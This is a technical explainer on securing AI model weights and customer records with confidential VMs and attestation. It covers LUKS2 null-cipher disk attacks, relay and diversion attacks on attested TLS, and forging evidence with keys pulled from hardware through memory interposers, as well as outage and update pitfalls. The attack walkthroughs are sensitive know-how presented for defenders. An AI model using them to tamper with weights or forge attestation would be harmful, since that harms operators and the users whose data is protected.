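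There is still little evidence that this works. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, notes that the public example runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The example therefore tests the policy's logic but not the hardware or the delivery of a real key.

The specification's test suite has 91 cases in four levels, and the reference software passes them all. The cases cover the manifest's signatures, the release decision, the rules for running workloads and the records of derived models, but they use synthetic certificates and don't check the cryptographic signatures on GPU evidence. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers. Those runs are better evidence than the test suite, but an operator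 would still need to repeat them on its own machines.

The broker will give the key to an approved serving program even if the program has a function that exports the weights, and that function will still work. The builder therefore has to check the program for such functions before signing the manifest. The broker also cannot detect whether an attacker has extracted a signing key from a chip.

### Why encryption doesn't pin the weights

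Linux disk encryption doesn't guarantee that a disk opened with the right key contains the right weights. Confidential VMs often use LUKS2, a format designed to protect data on lost or stolen disks. It normally encrypts data in 16-byte blocks and stores nothing that would reveal a change.

A malicious host can therefore alter an encrypted block, and the VM will decrypt it to 16 random bytes without an error. That replaces eight weights in the example's model. The attacker can't choose the new values, but about half of random FP16 values are far too large for normal weights, and a few such values could badly damage the model's answers, as a bit flip can.

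The host can also restore an older version of a block. Red Hat (2026) warns that Linux's optional integrity checks for encrypted disks don't prevent this, because the host can restore the old check values too. If two releases share a data key and a disk layout, the host could restore the older release's model.

Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) describes a much more powerful attack, which affected eight confidential computing systems. A LUKS2 disk starts with a header that contains the encrypted data key and names the encryption method. Nothing protected the header from changes, and one of the methods Linux accepts is a "null cipher" that returns data unchanged. The attack on a model server would work as follows:

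1. The attacker replaces the encrypted weights with unencrypted weights of their own and changes the method in the header to the null cipher.
2. The VM presents valid evidence, and the broker releases the passphrase for the disk.
3. The disk software opens the header with the passphrase and "decrypts" the weights with the null cipher. It reports no error.
4. The VM loads the attacker's weights.

Any secrets the VM writes to such a disk are also unencrypted. The broker can't detect the attack because the hardware and software it checks are genuine.

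In older versions of cryptsetup, the Linux disk encryption tool, the attacker could use the null cipher for the stored data key as well, and the disk would then open with any passphrase. Version 2.8.1 rejects a null cipher for the key unless the passphrase is empty, but it still accepts one for the data itself, to support old disks. To exploit this, an attacker needs a header from a disk created with the VM's passphrase, which is easy to get for someone who controls the storage.

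Trail of Bits found no sign that anyone had used the attack. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw in one of the affected systems, Constellation, at a severity of 8.3 out of 10. Seven of the eight projects had released fixes by 30 October 2025, and the eighth, Confidential Containers, said the affected code wasn't in production. Besides installing the fixes, operators need to withdraw their approval of the vulnerable versions.

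The VM should first copy the header into protected memory so that it can't be changed between being checked and being used. Trail of Bits then recommends checking a message authentication code, a short value that only someone with a secret key can compute. Two of the projects chose this method, while the other five check that each field in the header has a safe value, which also works with existing disks. A VM can also include the header's settings in its measurements and let the verifier decide whether to accept them.

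These fixes protect the header but not the encrypted blocks after it. Red Hat sees no good defence in Linux against an attacker replaying old blocks, but this problem mainly affects disks that the VM writes to. The weights never change after release, so the VM can decrypt each block and then use dm-verity to check it against the approved root hash. An altered block, an old block and a block from an attacker's unencrypted disk would all fail that check.

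## Relayed and forged evidence

An attacker can pass every check on signatures, measurements and digests without breaking any cryptography. In a relay attack, they answer a check on their own machine with genuine evidence from an approved one. They can also extract a signing key from a real chip and sign false evidence with it. The signatures are valid in both cases, so the verifier also has to check who is presenting the evidence and which chip it came from.

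### How a relay works

Most research on relays concerns attested TLS, in which a client receives a server's evidence while the two set up an encrypted connection. In the running example, a customer's app might check the model server this way before sending it a question.

In an ordinary TLS connection, the client picks a secret number x and sends gˣ, and the server picks y and sends gʸ. Both can then compute the shared secret gˣʸ, but an eavesdropper can't. The server also signs the messages with the private key that matches its certificate, which proves whose server it is.

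*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines two attested TLS protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF proposal. In both, the server sends evidence instead of an ordinary certificate and signs with a newly created key. The client learns what software the server runs but doesn't check whose server it is.

If the evidence contains only the client's nonce, a relay has four steps:

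1. The client tries to connect to the server, but reaches the attacker's machine and sends it a nonce.
2. The attacker forwards the nonce to the genuine server.
3. The genuine server returns fresh evidence containing the nonce.
4. The attacker passes the evidence to the client, which accepts it and sends its private data to the attacker.

If the evidence also contains the server's public key, the attacker can complete step 4 only with the matching private key, which should never leave the TEE.

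A diversion attack sends the client to a different machine that can itself pass attestation. According to Sardar and colleagues, the client accepts any server that runs the same software in a TEE, so one compromised TEE anywhere puts every such connection at risk.

| Attack | What the attacker must already hold |
|---|---|
| Relay of evidence that contains only a nonce | Control of the client's connection, and a way to send requests to the genuine server |
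| Relay of evidence that contains a nonce and a public key | The same, plus the matching private key |
| Diversion | Control of the client's connection, and the attestation key of any one accepted machine |

### Seven ways of binding evidence to a connection

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, modelled seven choices of report data in ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The ESORICS security conference accepted their paper in 2026. None of the seven choices prevented relays:

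| | Report data contains | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's TLS nonce | Meta's AI service, as of July 2026 |
| 2 | A separate attestation nonce | |
| 3 | An early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | |
| 4 | The server's public key | |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, an industry group's prototype and Meta's updated specification |
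| 7 | 2, 3 and 4 | An earlier version of the IETF proposal |

The table combines the July slides with a later list from *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026). Meta's fix after the WhatsApp audit was to add the nonce, which is among the methods that failed. The auditors had not found the relay attack. Sardar (2026) notes in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* that their review didn't use formal methods.

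The fix still stops the replay of old reports and keys, which was the auditors' concern. To attack Meta's updated protocol, someone needs the private key for the connection in progress.

To compare possible fixes, the researchers distinguish three levels of binding:

| Level | The evidence is tied to | Which depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shared secret | gˣ and gʸ |
| 2 | The client's handshake key | The shared secret and each side's complete first message |
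| 3 | The client's application key | The shared secret and all messages up to the server's last handshake message |

Each level includes the ones above it in the table. Level 3 matters most because the client encrypts its private data with the application key. But a server that sends evidence during the handshake has to produce it before that key exists. Sardar and colleagues propose a change to the server's signature that reaches level 2. They doubt that any method confined to the handshake can reach level 3.

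### CVE-2026-33697 and the later advisories

The researchers reported the problem to Cocos AI, a system for running AI in confidential VMs, on 7 October 2025. The public entry, CVE-2026-33697, appeared on 26 March 2026. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the problem affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel hardware, and there was no patch at the time. An attacker must first extract the server's temporary TLS key, through physical access or by exploiting a leak in the processor. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists the severity as 7.5 out of 10, with local access required and high attack complexity.

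In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accepted the finding on behalf of Cocos AI. They argued that their protocol is secure as long as the key stays inside the TEE, but that a good design shouldn't rely on that assumption alone. In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Oina and Miladinovic later announced a new version with level 2 binding.

Sardar and colleagues list 14 published entries as of September and expect about 26 more. The 14 entries describe fewer than 14 distinct problems. Three describe the same flaw in Cocos AI, and five cover code packages from one company, Privasys, that all fail to link the evidence to the connection.

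The three critical entries also include problems that a better handshake wouldn't fix. Cocos AI's verifier could accept an AMD report with empty or missing report data, and Contrast's policies failed to detect some substituted software images. The example's verifier should have a test for each of these mistakes.

Some groups responded quickly. The industry group archived its prototype in July, and the editors withdrew the IETF proposal a day later. Privasys switched to a different method in September. Sardar and colleagues say that Contrast and Meta's service are still vulnerable.

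They also compare the 7.5 rating with lower ratings for hardware attacks, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison isn't very convincing, because two of the most serious hardware attacks have no rating, and a relay against Cocos AI needs a key that an attacker might have to get by attacking the hardware.

### Can the private key leak without a physical attack?

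How much these results matter depends on how an attacker could get the private key. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) argues that only a physical attack is relevant. On this view, a TEE doesn't promise to prevent bugs in the serving program, known firmware flaws show up in the evidence, and an unknown flaw would defeat the TEE anyway. So if attackers can't physically reach the machine, a relay that needs the key should be impossible.

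This seems too optimistic about software. The auditors of WhatsApp's service found two ways to run code inside the TEE without changing the launch measurement, and that code could have copied a private key. Operators have to plan for such bugs whether or not they count as failures of the TEE.

A key can also be guessable if it is generated from poor random numbers. Sardar and colleagues cite CVE-2025-62626, a flaw in which some AMD Zen 5 processors returned such numbers while reporting success. Software that relied on them could have created a predictable key. The evidence would still look normal, because the hardware signs whatever public key the VM puts in the report data. A VM restored from an old snapshot could have a similar problem if its random number generator repeated earlier output.

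The key-creating program on the example's machine should therefore combine several sources of randomness and add new randomness after every restart. The release team can check this when it approves the launch measurement.

### Attesting after the handshake

The researchers' preferred remedy is to finish the TLS handshake first and send the evidence over the encrypted connection. Both ends can then compute an exporter value from the connection's secrets, and the server includes it in the evidence:

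report data = SHA-512(nonce joined to exporter value)

An attacker in the middle has two connections, one to the client and one to the genuine server, and their exporter values differ. The genuine server's evidence contains the value for its own connection with the attacker, so the client rejects it. This check works even if the attacker has the server's signing key. But the software in the TEE must compute the exporter value itself, because otherwise an attacker could get it to sign the value from the client's connection.

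The client must also hold back private data until it has checked the evidence. Miladinovic and colleagues point out that application data can start to flow before attestation finishes, so the client could send private data to a workload it hasn't verified.

Sardar and colleagues argue that long-running services need to repeat attestation on an open connection anyway, so attesting during the handshake only adds complexity. This is a good argument for the example, where the machine's state can change after start-up. In April 2026, Sardar knew of no attacks on attestation after the handshake, but work on a formal security proof was still under way.

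### Binding evidence to the current key exchange

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, take a different approach with a system called TLSLatch. It puts a hash of the server's half of the key exchange into the evidence:

report data = hash(server label, key exchange group, gʸ)

An observer program inside the confidential VM monitors the server's connections and requests evidence only for a gʸ that it has detected the local server sending. On the client's machine, a gate lets the first message through and holds everything else. Once the evidence and the server's certificate both pass, the gate opens and the connection continues as ordinary TLS. If the evidence fails, the gate drops the waiting data. The server and client programs need no changes.

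Someone who steals the certificate's private key can claim the service's name, but still can't compute the keys for a connection that uses the genuine server's gʸ. In many older designs, one long-lived key both identifies the service and appears in the evidence, so stealing it defeats both checks.

With TLSLatch, an attacker can forward the evidence and gʸ but can't read the client's data without y, which exists only for that connection. If y leaks, the protection is gone. Sardar and colleagues argue that evidence must contain a shared secret to prevent relays. TLSLatch's evidence doesn't meet that requirement because gʸ is public, but the two designs protect against different leaks.

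The security argument by Gu and colleagues relies on the VM's kernel, TLS software and observer program. It covers only full handshakes, so clients have to turn off features that resume an earlier connection or send data in the first message. TLSLatch also has a faster batch mode that checks many connections together, but it would be unsuitable for customer data because a client may have sent its data before the check finishes.

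In tests on a server with Chinese-made Hygon processors, with clients on Linux, Windows and macOS, a 1 KB request took 57% to 66% less time with TLSLatch than with an open-source gateway that wraps the connection in a second encrypted tunnel. A 64 MB transfer took 44% to 82% less time than with the method used by Alibaba's confidential AI service. The example's AMD machine would need its own tests.

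TLSLatch doesn't help if the attacker controls an approved machine. In that case the evidence and the connection belong to the same machine, and the attacker can read its memory.

### Attesting before giving out a credential

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, recommends verifying each TEE before any application connection exists and giving a secret only to those that pass. The TEEs use this secret to authenticate their connections. A relaying machine never receives the secret, so it can't join those connections. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a product built on this pattern.

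The pattern is sound, but its security then depends on how the secret is delivered. If the provisioning service encrypts the secret to a public key in the evidence, anyone with the matching private key can read it. Van Lare's claim that only a genuinely attested TEE could hold the secret also depends on attackers being unable to forge evidence or read a TEE's memory.

Giving each machine its own credential, as the example's token issuer does, is also safer than sharing one secret among them.

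### What carries over to token issuance

Attested TLS checks a server, whereas in the example the attested workload is the client of the token issuer. The ProVerif models cover only attested servers, and Sardar and colleagues make no claims about other arrangements. The reasoning behind the attacks still helps, because the example's report data contains a nonce and a public key, like method 6:

| Finding about attested TLS | Token issuance in the example |
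|---|---|
| A nonce alone doesn't prevent a relay | Applies. Without the public key in the evidence, an attacker could get a token for their own key |
| Evidence containing a public key fails if the private key leaks | Applies. A thief with the key can sign requests as the workload |
| The client may send private data to the attacker | Applies only partly. The issuer sends back a token, which is useless without the private key |
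| The evidence doesn't cover the application key | Matters less. The records service checks a new proof of possession with every request |
| Any machine with the right software passes | Applies, unless the verifier also restricts which machines it accepts |

The issuer must therefore bind the token to a key. The workload also has an advantage over an attested server because it requests its own nonce from the issuer, while the server has to produce evidence for any client that asks. If the workload uses an ordinary TLS connection and checks the issuer's certificate, an attacker can't substitute a nonce from another request.

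This advantage disappears if the same VM also gives evidence to customers. An attacker could ask the issuer for a nonce and then send it to the VM while posing as a customer. The private key would still be missing, but the operator can rule out any confusion by adding a label, as TLSLatch does:

report data = SHA-512("token request" joined to nonce joined to public key)

Evidence for customers would have a different label, so the verifier would reject it in a token request.

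*PRA-TLS* (2026) covers an arrangement closer to the example's, in which a program in a TEE checks a client application. The TEE can't contact the client's attestation service directly, so the client application carries messages between them. A malicious application could forward the request to another machine that has the expected software. Preventing this is one of the design's four security requirements. The risk of such forwarding is another reason to allow report requests only from the program that creates the workload's key.

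The operator can reduce the harm from a leaked key by having the workload create a new key pair for every token. With ten-minute tokens and one minute of clock tolerance, a stolen key and token would work for at most 11 minutes after the token is issued. This mainly helps against a single leak, because an attacker who can keep reading the VM's memory could steal the new keys too.

If the workload connects directly to the issuer, its evidence could also include the connection's exporter value. A stolen key alone would then not be enough to request tokens over another connection. An attacker who stole both a token and its key could still use the token, because the records service can't observe the connection to the issuer.

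A leaked VM private key would do more damage in the exchange with the key broker, which sends the VM a sealed decryption key for the weights. Someone with the private key could unseal the decryption key, decrypt the weights and keep them permanently. The VM should use a separate key pair for that exchange and erase that pair's private key as soon as it has the decryption key.

### Keys taken from real hardware

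In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small device placed between a memory module and its socket. The attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. Under one key, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes, so someone who watches the memory traffic can recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them.

| Attack | Memory | Cost | Access | Result |
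|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Low | Physical, to the memory | Broke Intel SGX, a TEE for single programs |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Low | Physical, to the memory | Extracted secrets from protected memory by making two addresses refer to the same place |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Physical, to the memory, plus control of the host's software | Extracted Intel attestation keys and forged SGX and TDX evidence |

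Hacken's *SGX WireTap and Battering RAM* describes the DDR4 attacks as simple and cheap. According to Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security*, the two attacks broke Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP.

The DDR5 result matters most for new servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts, although earlier work had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000. They extracted a signing key from an Intel machine with the top attestation status, `UpToDate`. With that key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report without running anything in a TEE. A verifier that required current firmware would have accepted the reports.

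The researchers also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA's confidential computing attestation while running without any TEE protection.

The example's verifier ties the GPU's evidence to the processor's by requiring a hash of the GPU report in the VM's report data. A forged processor report could contain the hash of any GPU's report, so this link depends on the processor's key staying secret. Someone with a stolen Intel key could also report the approved model digest while running any weights.

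Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential VM on AMD's newest server processors, even with a feature enabled that is meant to hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor. They did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key, so this experiment is weaker evidence that AMD reports can be forged.

That difference protects the example less than it might seem to. An attacker could start the operator's approved VM on an AMD server at home, get a genuine report from its chip, and read the workload's private key from memory. If the verifier accepted any genuine AMD chip, the attacker could get a token and the key to the weights without going near the operator's machine.

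Secret, one of the systems the researchers broke, is a blockchain that runs private programs in SGX. It gave every participating machine the same master key, so the researchers could get the key that protected the whole network by attacking one machine they owned.

### Why the chip makers don't plan a fix

Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope. They say that TEEs in servers don't fully protect against someone with physical access, and that the data centre's operator is responsible for keeping such people out. This position suits a company that trusts its cloud provider's physical security but wants protection from other customers and from compromised host software.

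It is less satisfactory for a service whose users have been told they needn't trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues found this gap in several blockchain systems. Some of these let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, so an attacker could choose where to physically put the machine.

Intel indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode, so a software update won't solve the problem. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write, but it protected only 512 MB of memory, while the server version supports up to 1 TB. Sakurai doesn't expect a robust hardware fix in 2026 and notes that Intel has discontinued the older version, partly because of its performance.

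In the example, the chip makers' position means that attestation gives little protection against a cloud provider's technician who can open the server. If the operator considers that technician a threat, it has to rely on locked racks, supervised maintenance and its contract with the provider, or run the hardware itself. Attestation can still help against attackers who have physical access only to their own machines.

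### Lists of permitted machines

Every major server TEE exposes an identifier unique to the processor, so a verifier can accept only listed machines in known, guarded locations. Chuang and colleagues call this more restrictive than checking that a machine is in an approved cloud.

The list of machines also stops many forgeries. The chip maker's certificate links each attestation key to the chip it came from. If the verifier reads the chip's identifier from that certificate, a key stolen from a server in someone's home won't match any machine on the list.

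The list of permitted machines doesn't help if someone physically attacks a machine on it, or took that machine's keys before the operator bought or rented it. IETF participants also asked how a relying party would get the legitimate identifiers. For rented machines, the cloud provider would supply them, and it could lie about where its machines are.

The list also needs routine updates. A cloud provider may move the example's VM to a different host for maintenance, and the verifier would then reject the VM until someone added the new host's chip. The operator can avoid this by reserving particular machines or getting a small pool of hosts approved in advance. The release team should never let the serving machine add its own chip to the list.

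### Proving where a machine is

Several schemes try to give the verifier stronger evidence of a machine's location or owner:

| Scheme | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD certifies a signing key for a particular cloud provider, whose machines use it in place of the chip's own key | Works only with AMD and is meant for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner signs a certificate containing its identifier | Supports only SGX and TDX |
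| Data Center Execution Assurance | A TPM, certified by the cloud provider, links the TEE to the provider's machine | Adds the TPM's own weaknesses and takes about 300 to 550 ms to produce its evidence |
| Proof of Cloud | Several organisations keep a shared, signed register of chips and their locations | Adding a machine requires costly checks and a majority vote |

The limitations come from Sakurai, who proposes a competing scheme. Each of the four relies on a person or organisation that has seen the machine, or on a provider's records, to establish its location. The processor's evidence then shows that the machine is the one they registered. The hardware measures a VM directly, but none of the four measures location that way.

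In the example, a VLEK could be the easiest option if the cloud provider supports it. The verifier would require a certificate for that provider, and the VM could move between the provider's hosts without anyone updating a list of allowed hosts. But the verifier would accept any of the provider's machines that has such a key, including ones the operator knows nothing about, and the operator would have no protection from the provider's own staff.

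### TEE Anchor

TEE Anchor, which Sakurai's company Acompany published in September 2026, turns a list of machines into a set of certificates. The organisation that manages a machine checks the chip maker's certificate or the machine's evidence, reads the chip's identifier, and signs a certificate containing it. A verifier makes its usual checks on the evidence, then compares the identifier in the evidence with the one in the organisation's certificate. If they match, the organisation has vouched for this machine.

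The design works with Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA, and doesn't need a TPM. The organisation can also revoke a certificate when it sells a machine or suspects an attack, without waiting for the chip maker.

The extra check took about 5.2 ms on TDX, or 36% of the time for ordinary verification. On SGX, it took 5.5 ms, which was only 4.5% of the ordinary time because ordinary verification there included a call to a remote service. Checking for revoked certificates added less than 1 ms. The AMD and Arm checks each took less than 10 ms, but Sakurai ran both on an Intel machine, and the Arm evidence came from an emulator. These times are negligible for a token that lasts ten minutes.

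Sakurai claims that the scheme defeats relayed evidence even if an attacker can forge reports with a stolen key. On AMD machines, however, the design takes the chip's identifier from the report itself, so a forged report could pass unless the ordinary verification also compares that identifier with the one in AMD's certificate.

The claim that TEE Anchor also prevents relays in attested TLS depends on Sakurai's assumption that only a physical attack can expose the server's key. If a software bug exposes the key, a relay can present genuine evidence from a properly registered machine. The operator therefore still needs to bind evidence to the connection, or tokens to a key.

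TEE Anchor also assumes that attackers have no physical access to the organisation's own machines. Its certificate shows that the organisation accepts responsibility for a chip, but the verifier still has to trust the organisation's building, staff and suppliers. If the organisation sold a machine without revoking its certificate, it would be vouching for hardware that the buyer can open.

The example has one verifier and a few serving machines, so a signed list of chip identifiers gives it most of TEE Anchor's benefit with less work. TEE Anchor makes more sense for a cloud provider with thousands of machines and many customers who run their own verifiers. If the operator suspects that someone has taken keys from a listed machine, it should immediately remove the chip from the list and stop the key broker from releasing more keys to that machine. It should also assume the attacker has copied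 the weights.

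## Outages, updates and wrong settings

Most refusals will probably come from outages, updates and mistakes rather than attacks. A sound machine can fail to get a token when a certificate service goes down, a cloud provider updates its firmware, or somebody deploys a model before the release team has approved it. The greater danger is that an engineer under pressure to restore service will then loosen a check. Nobody may notice for months, because a check that accepts everything produces no errors.

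### Which checks should fail open

A system fails open if it grants access when a check can't finish, and fails closed if it refuses access. A worldwide Google Cloud outage on 12 June 2025 shows why some services should fail open. According to Google's account, quoted in Willison (2025), a policy change with blank fields reached every region within seconds. Service Control, which checks customers' quotas, had no error handling for the blank fields and crashed repeatedly. In a statement reproduced on Ventrata's status page, Google then promised to make these checks fail open so that customers' requests would still go through.

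That makes sense for a quota, since the worst result is that some customers exceed their limits for a while. A token issuer that failed open would let any machine read customer records during an outage, and an attacker could cause the outage on purpose. For the example, the choices look like this:

| Check | If it can't finish | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a customer records token | Fail closed | Nobody can undo a leak of records |
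| Evidence for the weights' decryption key | Fail closed | Nobody can take the key back |
| The records service's extra list of withdrawn digests | Fail open | The issuer checks the digest again at the next renewal |
| Limit on questions per customer | Fail open | A few customers ask too many questions |

Failing closed doesn't have to stop the whole service. Without a token, the support assistant can still answer general questions, and support staff can look up records through their own accounts. Manual access to records matters much more in a hospital, where a missing record could hurt someone, and the operator should prepare it before the first outage.

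### What an outage costs

Suppose each token requires the issuer, the verifier and a certificate service. Each is available 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently:

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.997003

(1 − 0.997003) × 8,760 hours = 26.3 hours a year

One such service would be down for 8.8 hours a year, and each further link in the chain adds nearly as much downtime. NVIDIA's status page (2025) lists separate services for remote attestation, reference values and certificate revocation. A verifier that needed all three every time would lengthen the chain to six links and raise the total downtime to about 52 hours a year.

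Total downtime is lower when services fail together than when they fail separately, but the operator loses several at once. Microsoft's *Mitigated*, a notice about an outage in the West US region, lists Azure Attestation (Microsoft's verifier) and Key Vault (its key broker) among the affected services.

Machines that already hold tokens can keep working for a while:

outage survived = token lifetime − time between renewals

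A 60-minute token renewed at half-life always has at least 30 minutes left, so the machine rides out any outage of up to 30 minutes. But a longer token also gives a withdrawn model longer access. With new evidence for each token and the delays assumed earlier, the trade looks like this:

| Token lifetime | Renewed every | Outage survived | Longest access after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 16 minutes |
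| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 66 minutes |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours 6 minutes |

Renewing earlier gains three minutes in the second row without slowing revocation. It requires 720 evidence checks per machine per day, which seems manageable for a few machines. The operator should test that rate first, because all the VMs on a host share AMD's security processor and the host can throttle their access to it, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*.

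A second verifier in another region would help with longer outages. If it also had 99.9% availability and the two never failed for the same reason, it would cut the 26 hours to about 17.5. The two would need separate copies of the approved list, because the example's verifier rejects every machine once its copy is more than five minutes old.

### When a service is unreachable

Phala Network's *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (2025) describes a typical case. Phala rents out confidential VMs on Intel hardware, where a program on the host helps produce the signed evidence. At 23:43 that program failed on one server. VMs there could not get evidence, and no new VM could start. Phala had no alert for this, so the first report came from a customer 71 minutes later. Engineers began investigating ten minutes after that, and at 02:43 they found the failed program and restarted it.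 The outage lasted 201 minutes.

The log had shown "No certificate data for this platform", which suggests a missing certificate rather than a stopped program. In the same month, *Certificate service errors* (ambient-gregory, 2025) reported a similar message, "No cache data for this platform", after Intel's certificate service returned a 404 error. An operator can tell a missing certificate from a stopped program sooner by monitoring the program and the certificate service separately.

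Retries can prolong an outage. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) records that traffic surged after an earlier fault on 3 February and overwhelmed the service that issues tokens to Azure programs in two US regions. Other systems retried aggressively, and Microsoft added capacity twice, but the backlog of requests overwhelmed it both times. Engineers then removed all traffic, repaired the servers and let requests back gradually, nearly six hours after the trouble began. *Azure outage disrupts VMs and identity services for over 10 hours* (Singal, 2026) includes the earlier fault in its longer total. A workload that gets no answer should therefore wait about 1 second before retrying, then 2, 4 and 8, with a random amount added each time.

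The verifier also stops if it can't read its policy. In December 2025, Azure's management service for US government customers lost access to its authorization policies for about three hours after an automatic key rotation. The equivalent service in China had failed the same way three hours earlier. The failures were so close together because Microsoft had created both keys on the same day in February. Staggered rotation dates would have left time to learn from the first failure.

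Skipping the certificate check is a quick but unsafe fix when the certificate service is unreachable. A stored copy of the certificate is usually enough, because a chip's certificate changes only with its firmware. Secret Network's *Troubleshooting* explains that its verification tool uses stored data by default if AMD's service is overloaded or down, but is designed to fail in strict mode. *Troubleshooting* advises users to switch strict mode off or wait. Switching it off is reasonable only if the stored data has not expired.

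A rate limit can also look like an outage. NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 it would slow down requests made to its attestation services without an API key, so the remedy is to get a key.

During any of these outages, staff should avoid restarting the serving machines. A running machine has its decrypted weights in memory, but after a restart it would need a key from the key broker, which can't release one until the verifier is back.

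### Expired and outdated collateral

Besides the evidence, a verifier needs signed data from the chip maker, called collateral: certificates, revocation lists and tables of current patch levels. Intel's collateral expires 30 days after download, according to Intel's *Infrastructure setup*.

In *Azure THIM has expired*, Curtis (2025) reported in May 2025 that a set of services wouldn't start, with the error "The certificate validity has expired", because Azure's cache was supplying Intel data from 2023. Malepati (2024) had already complained in *Expired SGX Attestation Collateral from Azure THIM* about data due for replacement in March 2023. A Microsoft representative replied that the old baseline was deliberate, since a newer one would lock out customers who hadn't updated their software. Microsoft's *Trusted Hardware Identity Management* says that Azure Attestation doesn't check the replacement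 date and passes the evidence anyway.

Old collateral stopped one customer's services, although Microsoft's own verifier accepts it. Microsoft has prioritized availability, which may suit most of its customers, but an operator protecting customer records can require a newer baseline in its own Azure Attestation policy.

It's better to download new collateral daily than to ignore its expiry date. Daily downloads leave about 29 days to repair a failed download, and an alarm should go off when a week remains. Intel's verification library makes it possible to ignore the expiry date because it reports expired collateral separately from its other results (Intel, 2023). But a verifier that never gets new collateral will miss revoked keys and newly discovered flaws.

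Collateral can also be a year behind on security updates without having expired. Intel releases an "early" version once a flaw is public and a "standard" version 12 months later. The standard version is the default (Scott_R_Intel, *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*). Beekman (*Act now*, 2025) points out that a provider could therefore put off security updates for a year and still pass attestation. Beekman works for Fortanix, which reported the problem to Intel in September 2024. Intel's remedy is a signed list of evaluation numbers, which rise with each security update. The verifier has to check that the number in its collateral is recent enough.

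The newest data can also be wrong. Intel admitted that the requirements in its early collateral had been too strict since mid-May 2025, so some machines received a lower status even though they already had a sufficient microcode update. Customers had to refresh their caches after Intel corrected the collateral. An operator who uses early collateral should test it on one machine first.

On AMD hardware, the item most likely to expire is the certificate revocation list (CRL). Anjuna's *Attestation verification configuration* describes a verifier that keeps each list for 24 hours by default and rejects all evidence if it can't get a current one. Anjuna's *Troubleshooting* suggests supplying a new list or relaxing the age limit. Relaxing the limit is safe only until the date AMD set for the next list.

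### Updates that change measurements

A firmware update changes the launch measurement even if the new firmware is better, so the verifier may refuse a machine that it accepted yesterday. Slides from Red Hat (2024) warn that the host may be unable to explain the change, because details of a flaw are still secret.

enclaive's *Renew Attestation Policy After Measurement Mismatch* shows a typical error, which gives the measurement "found" and the one "expected". It also provides a script that copies the found value into the policy for every VM of that type. enclaive does tell users to confirm first that the new value is legitimate. Under pressure, an engineer could easily skip that step, and if an attacker had changed the software, the script would approve the attacker's version everywhere.

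The approved value has to come from a source other than the refused machine. The operator can rebuild the firmware from source or get the new hash from the provider in advance. VPSBG, a hosting company, intends to give customers at least seven days' notice of a change, along with the new firmware, its hash and its source details, and to apply the change only when a VM reboots. Google records only the firmware's version number in one boot register, not its contents, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*. This avoids false alarms, but a verifier can't use that register to detect altered firmware with the same version number.

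GPUs can also produce harmless mismatches. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently turning off faulty memory channels, which changes their measurements. Drivers older than r550.127.05 reject the repaired GPUs, and upgrading the driver fixes this. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* also describes a failure where the verifier finds no reference values for the installed driver or GPU firmware. NVIDIA advises against using versions that keep failing.

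*Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot* (lripoll96, 2026) reports a fault that is harder to judge. An H100 on Google's cloud failed attestation after reboots in February and March, although its signature, certificates and software versions were all valid. Only the firmware measurement at index 9 didn't match, and it had the same wrong value both times. Google Cloud lists this as a known issue. Fully stopping and starting the VM clears it, but rebooting from inside the VM doesn't. An operator might approve the value because it never varies, without anyone having explained the firmware state it represents.

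Updates can also lock a VM out of its disk. Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates, which a machine uses to check its boot software, began expiring in June 2026. On Azure's Linux confidential VMs, the disk key depends on a measurement of these certificates. Microsoft's *Secure Boot certificate updates for Linux on Azure virtual machines* (2026) warns that replacing the certificates without resealing the key sends the VM into recovery mode. Microsoft recommends recreating the few affected VMs, which date from before April 2024. A VM left on the old certificates still boots but gets no new revocations, so leaving it unchanged is only a temporary option.

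### The order of a safe update

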